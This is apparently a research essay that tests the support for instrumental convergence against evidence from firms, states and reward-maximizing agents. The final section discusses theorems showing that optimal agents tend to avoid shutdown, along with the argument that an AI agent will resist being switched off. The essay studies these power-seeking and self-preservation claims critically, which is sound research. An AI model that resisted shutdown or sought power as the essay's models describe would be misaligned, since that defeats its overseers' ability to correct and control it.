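The result changes when rivals react. Suppose that *n* equal firms each choose the output that maximizes their own profit, given what the others produce. Each then earns (80/(*n* + 1))², which is 400 with three firms and 711 with two. If two of three firms merge, the merged firm earns 711, although its halves used to earn 800 between them. The third firm responds to the merger by selling more, and its profit rises from 400 to 711. Stephen Salant, Sheldon Switzer and Robert Reynolds drew attention to this problem in 1983. If the third firm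 had kept its output fixed, the merged firm would have earned 900 and the merger would have paid. So a profit maximizer doesn't always want to buy up its rivals, and whether it does in the model depends on what the economist assumes about the firms left outside. (Real mergers can also cut costs, which this model leaves out.)

### Friedman's billiard player

Businesspeople rarely calculate like this, and by the 1940s critics were citing surveys of managers to make this point. Milton Friedman replied in 1953 that an expert billiard player doesn't solve equations either, yet we could predict his shots well by assuming that he does. He argued that firms likewise behave as if they maximized their expected returns, and that economists should judge the assumption by its predictions.

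Friedman gave two reasons for trusting the maximization assumption. The first was selection. A firm will prosper if its behavior happens to fit maximization and lose resources if it doesn't, whether habit, chance or something else actually guides it. He gave more weight to the second reason, that economists had applied the assumption to countless problems and had repeatedly found nothing to contradict its implications. He conceded that this evidence was "extremely hard to document".

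An assumption that predicts prices well may still be a poor guide to whether firms seek power. Friedman thought that an assumption's success with one class of phenomena gives only some extra confidence about another. In one of his examples, he assumes that businesspeople maximize their returns by any means, "including acquiring or extending monopoly power", and uses this to predict when firms will adopt a shared system of delivery prices. The assumption is fine for that purpose, but the example can't be evidence that firms pursue monopoly power, because it assumes they do.

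### What selection favors

Friedman's argument from selection is incomplete, because firms can survive competition without maximizing profits. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they chose at random. If only one road has gas stations, an economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving later, even though none of them chose it for a reason. But that road might be a very slow one. Alchian also compared competition to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf.

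Surviving for long doesn't prove much skill either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company may have lasted a century through luck, and we can't tell whether it did without knowing how many others started.

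In 1964 Sidney Winter used formal models to find out when selection would leave only profit maximizers. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that the answer depended on several issues Friedman hadn't mentioned. Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, sets out the main ones:

- Firms have to stick to their rules for making decisions. If a firm acted at random every year, its past profits would be no guide to its future ones, and selection would have nothing to work on.
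- Profitable firms have to reinvest and grow, while unprofitable ones shrink.
- New firms with worse rules must not keep entering in large numbers.
- Conditions have to stay the same for long enough. The growth of successful firms can itself change prices, and with them which rule is the most profitable.

Even when these conditions hold, selection acts on what firms do, not on their reasons. If one baker calculates that 200 loaves a day is the most profitable output and another bakes 200 out of habit, they earn the same. Neither will drive out the other unless something like the price of flour changes, and stays changed long enough for the second baker to run out of money.

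Later models gave mixed results. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, report that profit maximizers take over when prices are fixed and all firms have the same technology, but that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones when prices respond to the firms' growth. In another paper, they quote the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who thought that anyone whose belief in profit maximization rests on selection should assume selection and see what follows.

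This can make firms more aggressive than profit maximization would justify. In the example above, two equal firms each sell about 27 units and earn 711. If one raises its output to 40 and the other doesn't react, the price falls from 47 to 33. The first firm now earns 533, but its rival earns only 356. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, argues that where firms have market power, such "spiteful" behavior can outlast profit maximization because it hurts competitors more than the firm itself. If both firms do it, each sells 40 units and earns nothing.

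Selection can also favor firms that hoard capital. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, model a firm whose earnings vary by chance and which fails when its capital runs out. A firm that maximizes the value of its payments to investors keeps capital only up to a certain level and pays out the rest. As an invented example, suppose a firm adds a million dollars to its reserves in 60 percent of years and loses a million in the others. If it pays out everything above five million, five bad years in a row will always be enough to ruin it, and such a run will eventually occur. If it starts with five million and lets its reserves grow without limit, it has an 87 percent chance of never failing. Dutta and Radner prove that if new firms behave in sufficiently diverse ways, then after a long time almost none of the survivors will have been maximizing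 profits.

These two models support instrumental convergence better than the monopoly example does. Neither requires anyone to want power or resources, yet the firms that do best in competition take more sales, or keep more capital, than a profit maximizer would. But selection may be weak among large firms, which are the ones people usually mean when they say that firms seek power. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes work by William Barnett, who found that large organizations were less likely to fail even when they were weak competitors. He attributed this to institutional advantages that protect them from selection.

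### Firms that choose at random

Another way to find out what optimization contributes to a result is to remove it from the model. Gary Becker did this in 1962 with the law of demand, which says that people buy less of something when its price rises. *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (Peck, 2006) describes Becker's consumer, who chooses at random from what her budget allows.

Suppose a consumer always spends her whole $12 budget on apples and pears, which cost $1 each. She might buy any number of apples from none to twelve, and on average she buys six. If the price of apples doubles, she can afford six at most, so her average falls to three. Even if her budget rises to $18, so that she can still afford six of each, she buys only 4.5 apples on average. Peck (2004) notes that Becker also considered consumers who try to keep buying what they bought before. When the price rises,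 some of them have to cut back because they can't afford the old combination.

So people buying fewer apples at a higher price is no evidence that they maximize anything. Winter counts falling demand curves among the successes of standard theory that can't distinguish it from its rivals. Moscati and Tubaro (2011), in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, call the as-if defense "weak" when they assess it against Becker's model. According to Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, Israel Kirzner objected at the time that Becker hadn't really eliminated rationality, because his consumers still take prices as given. The objection matters for market power, since a monopolist sets its own price.

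In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder had computer programs make random bids and offers in a simulated auction. The programs' only restriction was that they could never trade at a loss. On average they captured almost 99 percent of the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did. If a buyer values a good at $10 and never bids more, and a seller can make it for $4 and never accepts less, any trade between them creates $6 of value, whatever price they agree on. Programs without the restriction did much worse. In 1997 Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed that the random traders' prices come close to the theoretical price only when supply and demand have certain shapes, so the auction rules alone don't produce that price.

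The same treatment applies to power-seeking. If the town's monopolist picks its output at random between 0 and 80, its profit will average 1,067, compared with zero under competition. Market power is still valuable to a firm that doesn't know how to use it, because the value comes mostly from the demand curve.

Now offer the firm a license that excludes its rivals. A profit maximizer buys it at any price below 1,600. A firm that tosses a coin buys it half the time whether it costs 500 or 1,500, so long as it can pay, although at 1,500 it should expect to lose money. The pursuit of market power has therefore disappeared, while its usefulness remains. (This is the gap between Thorstad's Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit.)

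But an observer might not notice the difference between firms that seek power and firms that get it by chance. Suppose firms in a thousand towns each toss a coin to decide whether to buy a license for 500. About half will become monopolies and make 567 on average, while the rest make nothing. Once the firms start reinvesting their profits, almost all of the growth will be among the monopolies. Economists who then study the largest firms will find a lot of market power, even though none of the firms sought it.

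Firms can even become large without any advantage. Suppose 1,024 firms start at the same size, and each tosses a coin every year to decide whether it doubles or halves. After ten years, the largest 11 firms will on average have about 38 percent of their combined size. The French engineer Robert Gibrat suggested in 1931 that random proportional growth of roughly this kind explains why a few firms are so much larger than the rest. A list of giant companies is therefore weak evidence that firms seek size.

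### How close real firms come

Studies of pricing provide the most direct tests of profit maximization. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow (2019) examined American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains. To maximize profit, a chain should charge more in stores where shoppers care less about price, but most charged nearly the same everywhere. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that uniform pricing cost the median chain $16 million a year. People in the industry often mentioned inertia and concern for the brand's image as reasons. Price differences between chains, however, were broadly what a profit maximizer would choose.

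Avner Strulov-Shlain (2023) found that shoppers react to a price rise from $4.99 to $5.00 as if it were more than 20 cents. Retailers use prices ending in 99, but they price as if this effect were much smaller than it is, and he calculates that they forgo 1 to 4 percent of potential gross profits. Ali Hortaçsu and colleagues (2024) had access to a large American airline's internal models and found that its prices made more sense as the combined output of departments that each handled part of the problem than as the choices of a single decision-maker.

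Some firms miss much more than this. In an experiment that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published in 2013, consultants gave free advice on basic management to randomly chosen textile plants in India, and productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. Competition hadn't removed the badly run firms. Owners were reluctant to trust managers from outside the family, so a firm's size depended more on how many male relatives the owner had than on how well the firm was managed. Winter's second condition, that profitable firms grow, evidently didn't hold very well.

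These results are evidence against the literal assumption, but they only slightly weaken the case for power-seeking. If the town's monopolist missed 4 percent of its potential profit, it would still earn 1,536 and have almost as much reason to exclude its rivals. A chain also sets prices thousands of times under standing rules, whereas it buys competitors less often and its senior executives think about each purchase for longer.

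Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma (2021) looked for power-seeking in acquisitions of drug projects. When a project overlapped with the buyer's own products, the buyer was less likely to continue developing it, especially if the buyer faced little competition. They estimate that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in their sample were "killer acquisitions", made to stop a future rival. They started from a model of profit, but whether a company continued developing a drug doesn't depend on the model. Their findings are good evidence that some firms pay to avoid competition, although by their estimate more than nine in ten of the acquisitions had some other explanation.

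### Seeking control for other reasons

Other researchers began by watching how firms make decisions. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a firm as a coalition of people with conflicting goals, who settle for acceptable results and rely on standard procedures. In one department store, the buyers divided the cost of an item by 0.6 and rounded to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost $12 sold for $19.95. A program that followed such rules predicted 188 of 197 prices to the penny.

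Cyert and March's firms nevertheless try to control their surroundings. To avoid having to predict what others will do, they make long-term contracts and follow their industry's customary prices. Edith Penrose had made a similar point against Alchian in 1952. As Tokumaru explains, she thought uncertainty leads firms to change the conditions that cause it. This behavior is closer to instrumental convergence than the monopoly example, because a more predictable environment helps with almost any goal. But a contract that fixes next year's price also limits what the firm can do, and firms that seek a quiet arrangement with their competitors are not trying to take anything from them.

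Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik built a theory around control in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). In their resource dependence theory, an organization depends on another to the extent that it needs a resource, the other decides who gets it, and there are few alternative sources. Organizations try to reduce this dependence by merging with suppliers, inviting outsiders onto their boards or lobbying governments. The theory doesn't require them to maximize profit. However, Pfeffer and Salancik assume that organizations want to survive and keep their autonomy, which is close to assuming that they seek power.

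The evidence that firms seek power is mixed. Tiziana Casciaro and Mikołaj Piskorski (2005) studied mergers between American public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. Companies merged more often when their industries depended heavily on each other. They merged less often when one side was much more dependent than the other, even though the weaker side then had the most to gain from control. The stronger side presumably had little reason to agree.

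Managers may also want a larger firm for themselves. A common rule of thumb is that chief executives' pay rises with roughly the cube root of firm size, so the head of a firm ten times as large earns about twice as much. Olivier Blanchard, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer (1994) studied 11 firms that had received large sums from lawsuits to see what managers do with spare money. The money didn't improve the firms' business prospects, so a manager who served the shareholders would have paid much of it out to them. Most managers kept it in the firm and often spent it on acquisitions that went badly. Eleven firms is a small sample, but good opportunities are unlikely to have caused the spending, because the money came from lawsuits.

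Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2003) got nearly the opposite result with much more data. In the 1980s, many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, which gave managers more freedom. This made the study an especially useful test of power-seeking, because managers should have built more if they generally wanted empires. Instead, they closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones. Wages rose, while productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers may prefer a quiet life to active empire-building.

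### Firms and the people who run them

Nonprofit organizations are a better test of whether different goals lead to the same means. In 1990 a nonprofit hospital in Santa Cruz, California, bought a local rival. Michael Vita and Seth Sacher (2001) found that prices rose substantially afterward, and that the costs and quality of care didn't appear to explain the increase. A hospital without shareholders had acquired market power and used it, as a for-profit hospital might have. One merger can't establish a general tendency, but instrumental convergence predicts cases like this one, and they are hard to find in biology.

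Economics therefore gives good support to the claim that market power is useful for several objectives, but weaker support to the claim that firms generally pursue it. The evidence that they pursue it is mixed, because some of the firms studied paid to prevent competition, while others did less when given more freedom.

The studies of what firms do are fairly independent of the optimization model and of biology, but less independent of what we already know about people. An executive may want a larger firm for the salary or the status, just as some politicians want high office. People also run states, so the evidence that firms seek power and the evidence that states do may partly reflect the same human ambitions.

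## Do realist theories discover that states seek power or assume it?

Hans Morgenthau thought that people desire power by nature, so he would have expected to find ambitious people behind both firms and states. In *Politics Among Nations* (1948), he described all politics as a struggle for power. Because he built the desire for power into his theory, we can't use it to learn whether states would seek power if their leaders wanted something else. Johnson and Thayer also complain in *The evolution of offensive realism* (2016) that he never explained how to test for such a desire.

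In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), Kenneth Waltz treats power as a possibly useful means and writes that a state runs risks if it has too much or too little of it.

### Waltz's sensible states

Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) assumes that states have no authority above them, which scholars call anarchy, and that their main aim is to survive. According to Mearsheimer's *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), Waltz concluded that each state will try to be somewhat stronger than its likely rivals. If one state becomes much stronger, the others will "balance" against it by building up their own forces or forming an alliance. A bid for hegemony, or dominance over all other states in the system, should therefore fail. Waltz wrote that states "can seldom afford to make maximizing power their goal".

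Waltz denied that his theory required rational states. He relied instead on selection, in which states that follow successful practices tend to rise and the others fall behind. But his account of what a sensible state would do works like an optimization model. Mearsheimer calls this account the baseline, and thinks it has led some scholars to believe wrongly that Waltz assumed rationality throughout. There would be little conflict between great powers if they nearly always behaved like the states in the baseline, but Waltz thought they often behaved foolishly. Napoleonic France, imperial Germany, imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all tried to dominate their regions, which his sensible states avoid doing.

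So in Waltz's theory, the most extreme power-seeking comes from states that fail to optimize. This fits poorly with the common-cause hypothesis that theorists expect power-seeking because they assume optimization.

### Mearsheimer's five assumptions

John Mearsheimer's version, which scholars call offensive realism to distinguish it from Waltz's defensive realism, fits the hypothesis better. Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, sets out the five assumptions of Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001):

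1. No government stands above states.
2. Great powers have some ability to attack each other.
3. States can never be sure of each other's intentions.
4. Survival is the primary goal of great powers.
5. Great powers are rational. They understand their surroundings and think strategically about both the short and the long term.

Mearsheimer concludes that the best way for a state to survive is to be the most powerful state in the system. Great powers will therefore expand when they can and aim for hegemony. He thinks oceans put global hegemony out of reach, so great powers settle for dominating their own region.

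The first four assumptions give a state a reason to want power. The fifth, rationality, brings in optimization and takes the argument from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit. Without it, a state might have a reason to seek power and still not do so.

The fourth assumption is also close to instrumental convergence. Mearsheimer defends it by arguing that a state must survive to pursue any other goal, which is much the same as the usual argument that an AI agent will resist being switched off. His theory therefore assumes one of Bostrom's convergent goals, self-preservation, and uses it to derive another. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, replies that this is like claiming every firm's primary goal must be to stay in business. A cautious firm may avoid bankruptcy but give up its chance to grow.

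### When is hegemony worth the risk?

Several critics have pointed out that Mearsheimer's five assumptions add little to Waltz's, yet the two reach opposite conclusions. Slenzok explains that Mearsheimer goes wrong when he infers that a state should try to become a hegemon because it would be safer as one. Mearsheimer discusses five attempts at hegemony. Napoleonic France, Germany in both world wars, and Japan failed, usually ending in ruin. Only the United States succeeded, and its neighbors were unusually weak.

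Two states that both maximize their chance of survival can disagree about whether to seek hegemony. Suppose that a hegemon is certain to survive the next century and that a state that tries for hegemony and fails has an even chance. A state that thinks it has a 95 percent chance of surviving without a bid should make one only if the bid is more than 90 percent likely to succeed. A state that thinks its neighbors are more dangerous, and puts its chance of surviving without a bid at only 60 percent, should make one if the bid is more than 20 percent likely to succeed.

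### An arms contest

Optimizing can also lead a state to seek a limited amount of power. Suppose that two states dispute a province worth 100. Each decides how much to spend on arms, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total. If one state buys *x* units of arms and the other buys *y*, at a cost of 1 per unit, the first state expects

100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

When both states buy 25 units of arms, each has an even chance of winning and expects a net gain of 50 − 25, or 25. Neither can do better by buying a different amount. If one state bought 10 while the other stayed at 25, it would expect about 19, and if it bought 40, it would expect about 22. Both would do better if they bought no arms and split the province, for 50 each, but then either state could take the whole province by buying a single unit.

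These states waste half of the province's value competing for it, but they stop at 25 because the next unit of arms costs more than it adds. A state like Morgenthau's, which wants to dominate whatever the cost, would keep buying arms until it ran out of money.

How much the states buy depends partly on how decisive arms are. We can represent this by raising each state's arms to a power *m* before calculating its share. When both states have *x* units, one more unit is worth about 100*m*/(4*x*) to its buyer. They stop buying when this equals the cost of a unit, at 25*m* units each.

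| How decisive arms are (*m*) | Chance of winning with twice the rival's arms | Arms each state buys | What each state expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 59% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 67% | 25 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 74% | 37.5 | 12.5 |

The states in all three rows are equally rational. They differ in their weapons and terrain, which a theorist has to learn about from military history. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that states have less to fear from each other's arms if defending territory is easier than attacking it.

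### How sure does a state have to be?

Beliefs about the other side's intentions matter just as much. Suppose our first state is happy to split the province with a peaceful neighbor, but doesn't know whether it has one. A peaceful neighbor will always share, and a hostile one will buy 25 units of arms and fight. The state should buy 25 units too if it is sure its neighbor is hostile, about 10 if it thinks the chances are even, and none if it thinks the chance of hostility is one in four or less.

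In a 1992 article, *Anarchy is what states make of it*, Alexander Wendt made beliefs of this kind central to his criticism of Waltz. He argued that anarchy alone doesn't make states compete, because states learn from how they treat each other whether to expect an enemy or a friend. If aliens contacted us, he wrote, we wouldn't simply assume that they were about to attack, even though we would share no government with them. He later remarked that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones do.

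Mearsheimer's third assumption is a reply to this sort of argument, since a friendly state may not stay friendly. But our state could think there was a 20 percent chance of hostility and still buy nothing. To make it arm against so small a risk, we have to raise the stakes. If the province is worth 1,000 instead of 100 and a hostile neighbor still buys 25 units, the state should start arming once the chance of hostility passes 2.5 percent. Slenzok argues that Mearsheimer's use of uncertainty depends in the same way on treating survival as an absolute goal, one that no state would trade against anything else. Real governments make such trades whenever they spend money on pensions instead of tanks.

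The same assumptions can even lead to an argument for restraint. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that states are rational and put survival first, then ask whether such states should race to build superintelligent AI. They conclude that each state would prefer that nobody race, because a race could provoke a war or produce a system that its own makers can't control. States would race only if they expected others to, so inspections that could reassure them that others weren't racing would be enough to prevent a race. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that they assume states are rational and don't argue for it.

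Realists can assume that states optimize without predicting that they will pursue hegemony. Mearsheimer reaches that prediction by adding pessimistic beliefs about what other states might do and how safe a state would be without hegemony.

### What states have done

In *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994), the historian Paul Schroeder used European politics from 1648 to 1945 to test which beliefs about states are closer to the truth. He found that threatened states often hid, for instance by declaring themselves neutral, or tried to settle the problem through shared rules. Many joined the stronger side, which he thought was more common than balancing against it, especially among small states. Even Austria, Prussia and Russia each allied with Napoleon at some point.

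Schroeder's article is one historian's interpretation of three centuries and doesn't include a systematic count. Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman replied in 1995 that structural realism allows for more kinds of behavior than balancing, and that much of his evidence was therefore compatible with it. They may be right, but if the theory allows for more kinds of behavior, observing any one of them is weaker evidence for it.

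Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, looked beyond modern Europe, where scholars had developed the theory. From eight case studies of earlier or non-European systems, which also appear in the book *Balance of Power in World History* (2007), the nine researchers concluded that balancing is not a universal law. Assyria, Rome and the Chinese state of Qin, for example, each came to dominate the states around them. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a review of four books on the subject in Duck of Minerva, agrees that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory.

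These results count against Waltz's theory but don't clearly count against Mearsheimer's. If balancing often fails, a bid for hegemony is more likely to succeed than the European record suggests. Rome could hardly have dominated the Mediterranean without seeking a good deal of power. However, the eight cases weren't a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often such bids succeed.

Many states have also passed up power they could have had. In 1870 the United States Senate rejected a treaty to annex the Dominican Republic in a 28 to 28 vote, short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Fareed Zakaria, in *From Wealth to Power* (1998), argues that American leaders of the period often wanted to expand but were held back by a weak federal government and an uncooperative Congress. Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and then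 dismantled them. Rendall adds that Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands dropped out of great-power competition and survived, while some stronger states collapsed.

Rosecrance, in *War and Peace* (2002), cites this kind of restraint against Mearsheimer, pointing out that states sometimes don't assert capabilities they clearly possess. Mearsheimer can answer some of these cases. Slenzok reports that he explains the peace between the United States and Canada by nationalism, which can make a conquered country hard to rule. This may well be true, but it also protects the theory by adding a constraint to fit the behavior, just as the modeler used the flat tire to keep treating the commuter as an optimizer after she took the bus.

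Mearsheimer predicted that intense rivalry would return to Western and Central Europe after the Cold War, and it largely didn't. But he made the prediction on the assumption that American troops would leave, and they stayed.

### Are states rational?

Mearsheimer later defended the fifth assumption in *How States Think* (2023), where he and Sebastian Rosato argue that most states are rational most of the time. They examine ten decisions that other scholars have called irrational, including Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor and Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, and conclude that all ten were rational. They judge four other decisions to have been irrational, including the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

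Their verdicts depend on an unusual definition of rationality. They call a decision rational if the people who made it relied on a credible theory of how the world works and reached it through real deliberation. They reject the economists' definition, maximizing expected utility, because leaders rarely have the information to estimate the probabilities. So even if all their verdicts are correct, the book isn't evidence that states maximize expected utility.

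*How States Think* isn't evidence that rational states seek hegemony. Mearsheimer and Rosato count the expansion of NATO as rational because American officials relied on credible liberal theories about democracy and trade, although Mearsheimer considers the policy a disastrous mistake. If a government can rationally follow either realist or liberal theories, we can infer little from its rationality about how much power it will seek.

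Slenzok raises a different problem in criticizing offensive realism. The people who decide a state's policy have goals of their own, such as money or re-election, and can rationally pursue them even when this harms the country. A president who starts a foolish war to win an election may be an excellent optimizer. The war would then be neither the state's attempt to survive nor evidence against optimization. Economists study a similar problem in companies whose managers want the company to be larger than shareholders do.

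### Which states become great powers?

Even if real states don't calculate very well, selection might still produce the same behavior, as Waltz hoped. But selection for survival has become weak. Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) points out that about half of the countries on a map from 1816 no longer exist, but few have disappeared since 1945. Rendall observes that Norway, Niger and North Korea all survive with very different policies.

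Rendall argues that it is hard to become a great power and remain one. Sweden left the competition after the 17th century and enjoyed three fairly peaceful centuries. Prussia kept expanding, became the core of a united Germany, and ended up defeated and divided. Sweden is the better model for a state that wants security, but scholars who study great powers will spend more time on Prussia. Rendall compares great powers to the gamblers at a casino's top table. We can predict that they will bet heavily without knowing why they came, because only people who bet heavily get to sit there.

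Rendall claims that states that become and remain great powers behave as if they maximized influence, whether or not they intend to. Some expanded for religion and others for national glory. A conqueror who believes that God commands conquest isn't seeking territory as a means to something else, so this may not be instrumental convergence, even though different final goals led to the same behavior. The pattern could also arise because states with such beliefs grew large while most states with other beliefs did not expand, since a list of empires leaves out most states.

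Rendall adds that selection also takes place inside states. Voters tend to value security over conquest, so democratic politicians who offer security have an advantage. Rendall uses this to explain why so much of democratic Europe remained peaceful.

*Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony and the Power of the State* (Levine and Modica 2013) models selection between states mathematically. Societies in the model occasionally take land from each other, and the stronger one is less likely to lose it. In a simplified version with invented numbers, two states compete for ten provinces. While both hold some land, each has a 10 percent chance every year of taking a province from the other. A state that has lost everything has a 0.1 percent chance each year of regaining a province if its rival is the stronger state, and a 1 percent chance if its rival is the weaker one. In the long run, the stronger state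 holds all ten provinces 84 percent of the time, the weaker state holds them all 8 percent of the time, and the two share the land for the remaining 8 percent.

Nobody in this example wants an empire. The officials in Levine and Modica's full model do optimize, but they want tax revenue to spend on themselves, and they build up the state's power because it helps them collect taxes. The tendency toward hegemony arises because a state that has lost everything finds it hard to regain a foothold. Even if the two states were equally strong, each with a 1 percent chance of regaining a foothold, one or the other would hold all the land 69 percent of the time. A difference in strength determines which state usually holds it.

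Outsiders can remove the tendency toward hegemony. If interference from abroad disrupts a hegemon so much that its landless rival also has a 10 percent chance of regaining a foothold, one state or the other will hold all the land only 18 percent of the time. Levine and Modica use this to explain why hegemony lasted in some regions but not others. By their count, a single state dominated China for 72 percent of the 2,234 years after 221 BC, Egypt for 87 percent of 1,617 years and Persia for 84 percent of 1,201 years. The exceptions, India and post-Roman Europe, both had sizable outsiders who were hard to invade. England's population was about 8 percent of continental Europe's, while Mongolia's was less than half a percent of China's.

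The percentages depend on how Levine and Modica draw the boundaries. They count England as largely hegemonic on the island of Britain since 1066, although Scotland remained a separate kingdom for centuries. Their explanation of the exceptions also rests on just two cases. Still, the model gives a reason to expect large concentrations of power even if states don't pursue them, so a history full of empires is weaker evidence of power-seeking than it looks.

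### Chimpanzees and presidents

The biologists' evidence and the evidence about states are supposed to support instrumental convergence independently, but Johnson and Thayer connect them. They begin with chimpanzees at Ngogo, in Uganda, who over ten years killed 18 members of a neighboring group and enlarged their territory by more than 20 percent. Johnson and Thayer think this looks remarkably like how Mearsheimer expects states to behave.

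Mearsheimer predicts that states will look after themselves, maximize their power and fear each other. Johnson and Thayer match these predictions to three traits they say humans evolved: egoism, a desire for dominance, and suspicion of other groups. Our ancestors lived for millions of years without a government above their groups, and these traits helped them survive and reproduce. If leaders inherited the traits, Mearsheimer doesn't need anarchy between states to explain why they seek power, though anarchy removes restraints on leaders who seek it. Johnson and Thayer extend the theory to civil wars, election campaigns and competing firms.

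The evolutionary evidence is mixed. A note in the same issue of *Politics and the Life Sciences* as the article reports 153 killings attributed to chimpanzees and one attributed to bonobos. Humans are equally closely related to both. Johnson and Thayer reply that the conditions in which humans evolved matter more than the family tree, and were more like the chimpanzees'. They also stress that the evolved traits respond to circumstances, so people in a peaceful region may show much less of them.

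Johnson and Thayer describe their work as advancing consilience, and they offer two explanations of why nature and international politics look alike. One is convergent evolution, as with the wings of birds and bats. The other is inheritance, in which presidents seek power partly because their distant ancestors did. Convergence would give us two separate pieces of evidence that power is useful under anarchy, but inheritance would give us something closer to one, because state behavior would partly result from the same evolution that biologists study.

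Their theory attributes power-seeking mostly to traits that humans inherited from their ancestors. If they are right, much of the evidence from states and firms is evidence about humans. It would then tell us little about an AI agent, which has no such ancestors, although an agent that learned from human writing might pick up some of the same habits. If they are wrong, the evidence from states depends less on biology, but it is still mixed, since a few empires succeeded, several were ruined, and a larger number of countries never tried to build one.

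## What do the theorems about reward-maximizing agents assume?

The theorems in AI theory are the most precise support for instrumental convergence. They are about ideal agents, which have no evolved drives or desire for pay, so human ambition can't explain their results the way it may explain the evidence from firms and states.

The original theorems assume that the agent optimizes, meaning that it always follows the plan that earns it the most reward. They also assume equal weight for many possible reward functions, because nobody knows which rewards a future agent will pursue. The results describe what most of those functions favor.

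### Two rooms and a shutdown

The theorems describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in one of a fixed set of states and picks an action, and its next state depends only on its current state, the action and chance. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and its value is the total reward it brings in:

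*R*(*s*₀) + *γR*(*s*₁) + *γ*²*R*(*s*₂) + …

The discount rate *γ* lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If *γ* is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total. The agent is more patient the closer *γ* is to 1, and when *γ* is close to 0 it considers little beyond its next step.

In the main example of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, an agent starts in what we can call a hallway, where it can enter the left room, enter the right room or shut down. Whichever it does, it can never come back. Each room has an entrance and two spots. In the right room, the agent can stay at either spot indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay at only one, and if it visits the other it has to return at the next step.

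The paper defines an agent's power in a state as the average reward per step that it could get from there, if it followed the best policy for each of many reward functions:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the value of the best policy, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that reward. The total would grow without limit as *γ* approached 1, so the fraction in front turns it into an average per step.

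Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent gets the same reward forever, so its power is 1/2. At a spot in the right room it can pick the better of two rewards, so its power is 2/3. At the spot in the left room where it can stay, a very patient agent has a power of about 0.58, because it can benefit from the other spot only every second step.

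This definition assumes optimization, since it measures an agent's power by the best policy, whether or not the agent could find it. An appendix to the paper shows that this can give odd results. There is a policy on which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but you don't have the power to win the lottery. In the appendix's example, an agent could end up in any of five places, but two of them can each be reached only by a single action among an astronomical number of others. With random rewards, an agent that acts at random can expect a reward of 0.5. Once it has learned to reach the three easy places, it can expect 0.75. The main definition assigns it 0.83 from the beginning, as if it already knew how to reach all five.

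### What "most" means

In these theorems, "most reward functions" is defined by taking any reward function, shuffling which state gets which reward, and counting the resulting versions. For example, if the reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the other seven, moving the 1 around gives eight versions. Three of them make it best for the agent to go left, three to go right, and one to shut down. In the eighth, the 1 is in the hallway, which the agent is about to leave for good, so its choice makes no difference.

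The paper proves that if the options beyond one action contain a copy of the options beyond another, then at least as many versions favor the first action as favor the second. The agent must also have no other way to reach those states. A copy means the same options with the states relabeled. The right room contains a copy of the left room because the agent can do everything there that it can do in the left room, and can also stay at the second spot.

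The proof pairs each reward function that makes it better to go left with one that makes it better to go right, by swapping the rewards of the two rooms. No two functions get the same partner, so those that make left better can't outnumber those that make right better. The two groups can be equal in number, as in the example with a single 1.

With independent random rewards, a very patient agent goes right 47 percent of the time, goes left 29 percent and shuts down 24 percent. If it picked an action at random, it would shut down 33 percent of the time. The difference is modest because the environment is small. If the agent could settle in any of 99 places instead of these two rooms, it would shut down only 1 percent of the time. But an agent that cares only about its next step picks each action equally often, because each leads to a different state and those states are equally likely to have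 the highest reward.

The paper's results about shutdown in larger environments assume that the agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future. Such an agent tends not to end up in any given state where it could stay forever, as long as it has at least two other such states to choose from. This applies to shutdown, but also to a robot standing idle in the middle of a room. Shutdown differs because the agent can't leave it, so the agent can end up somewhere else only by avoiding shutdown.

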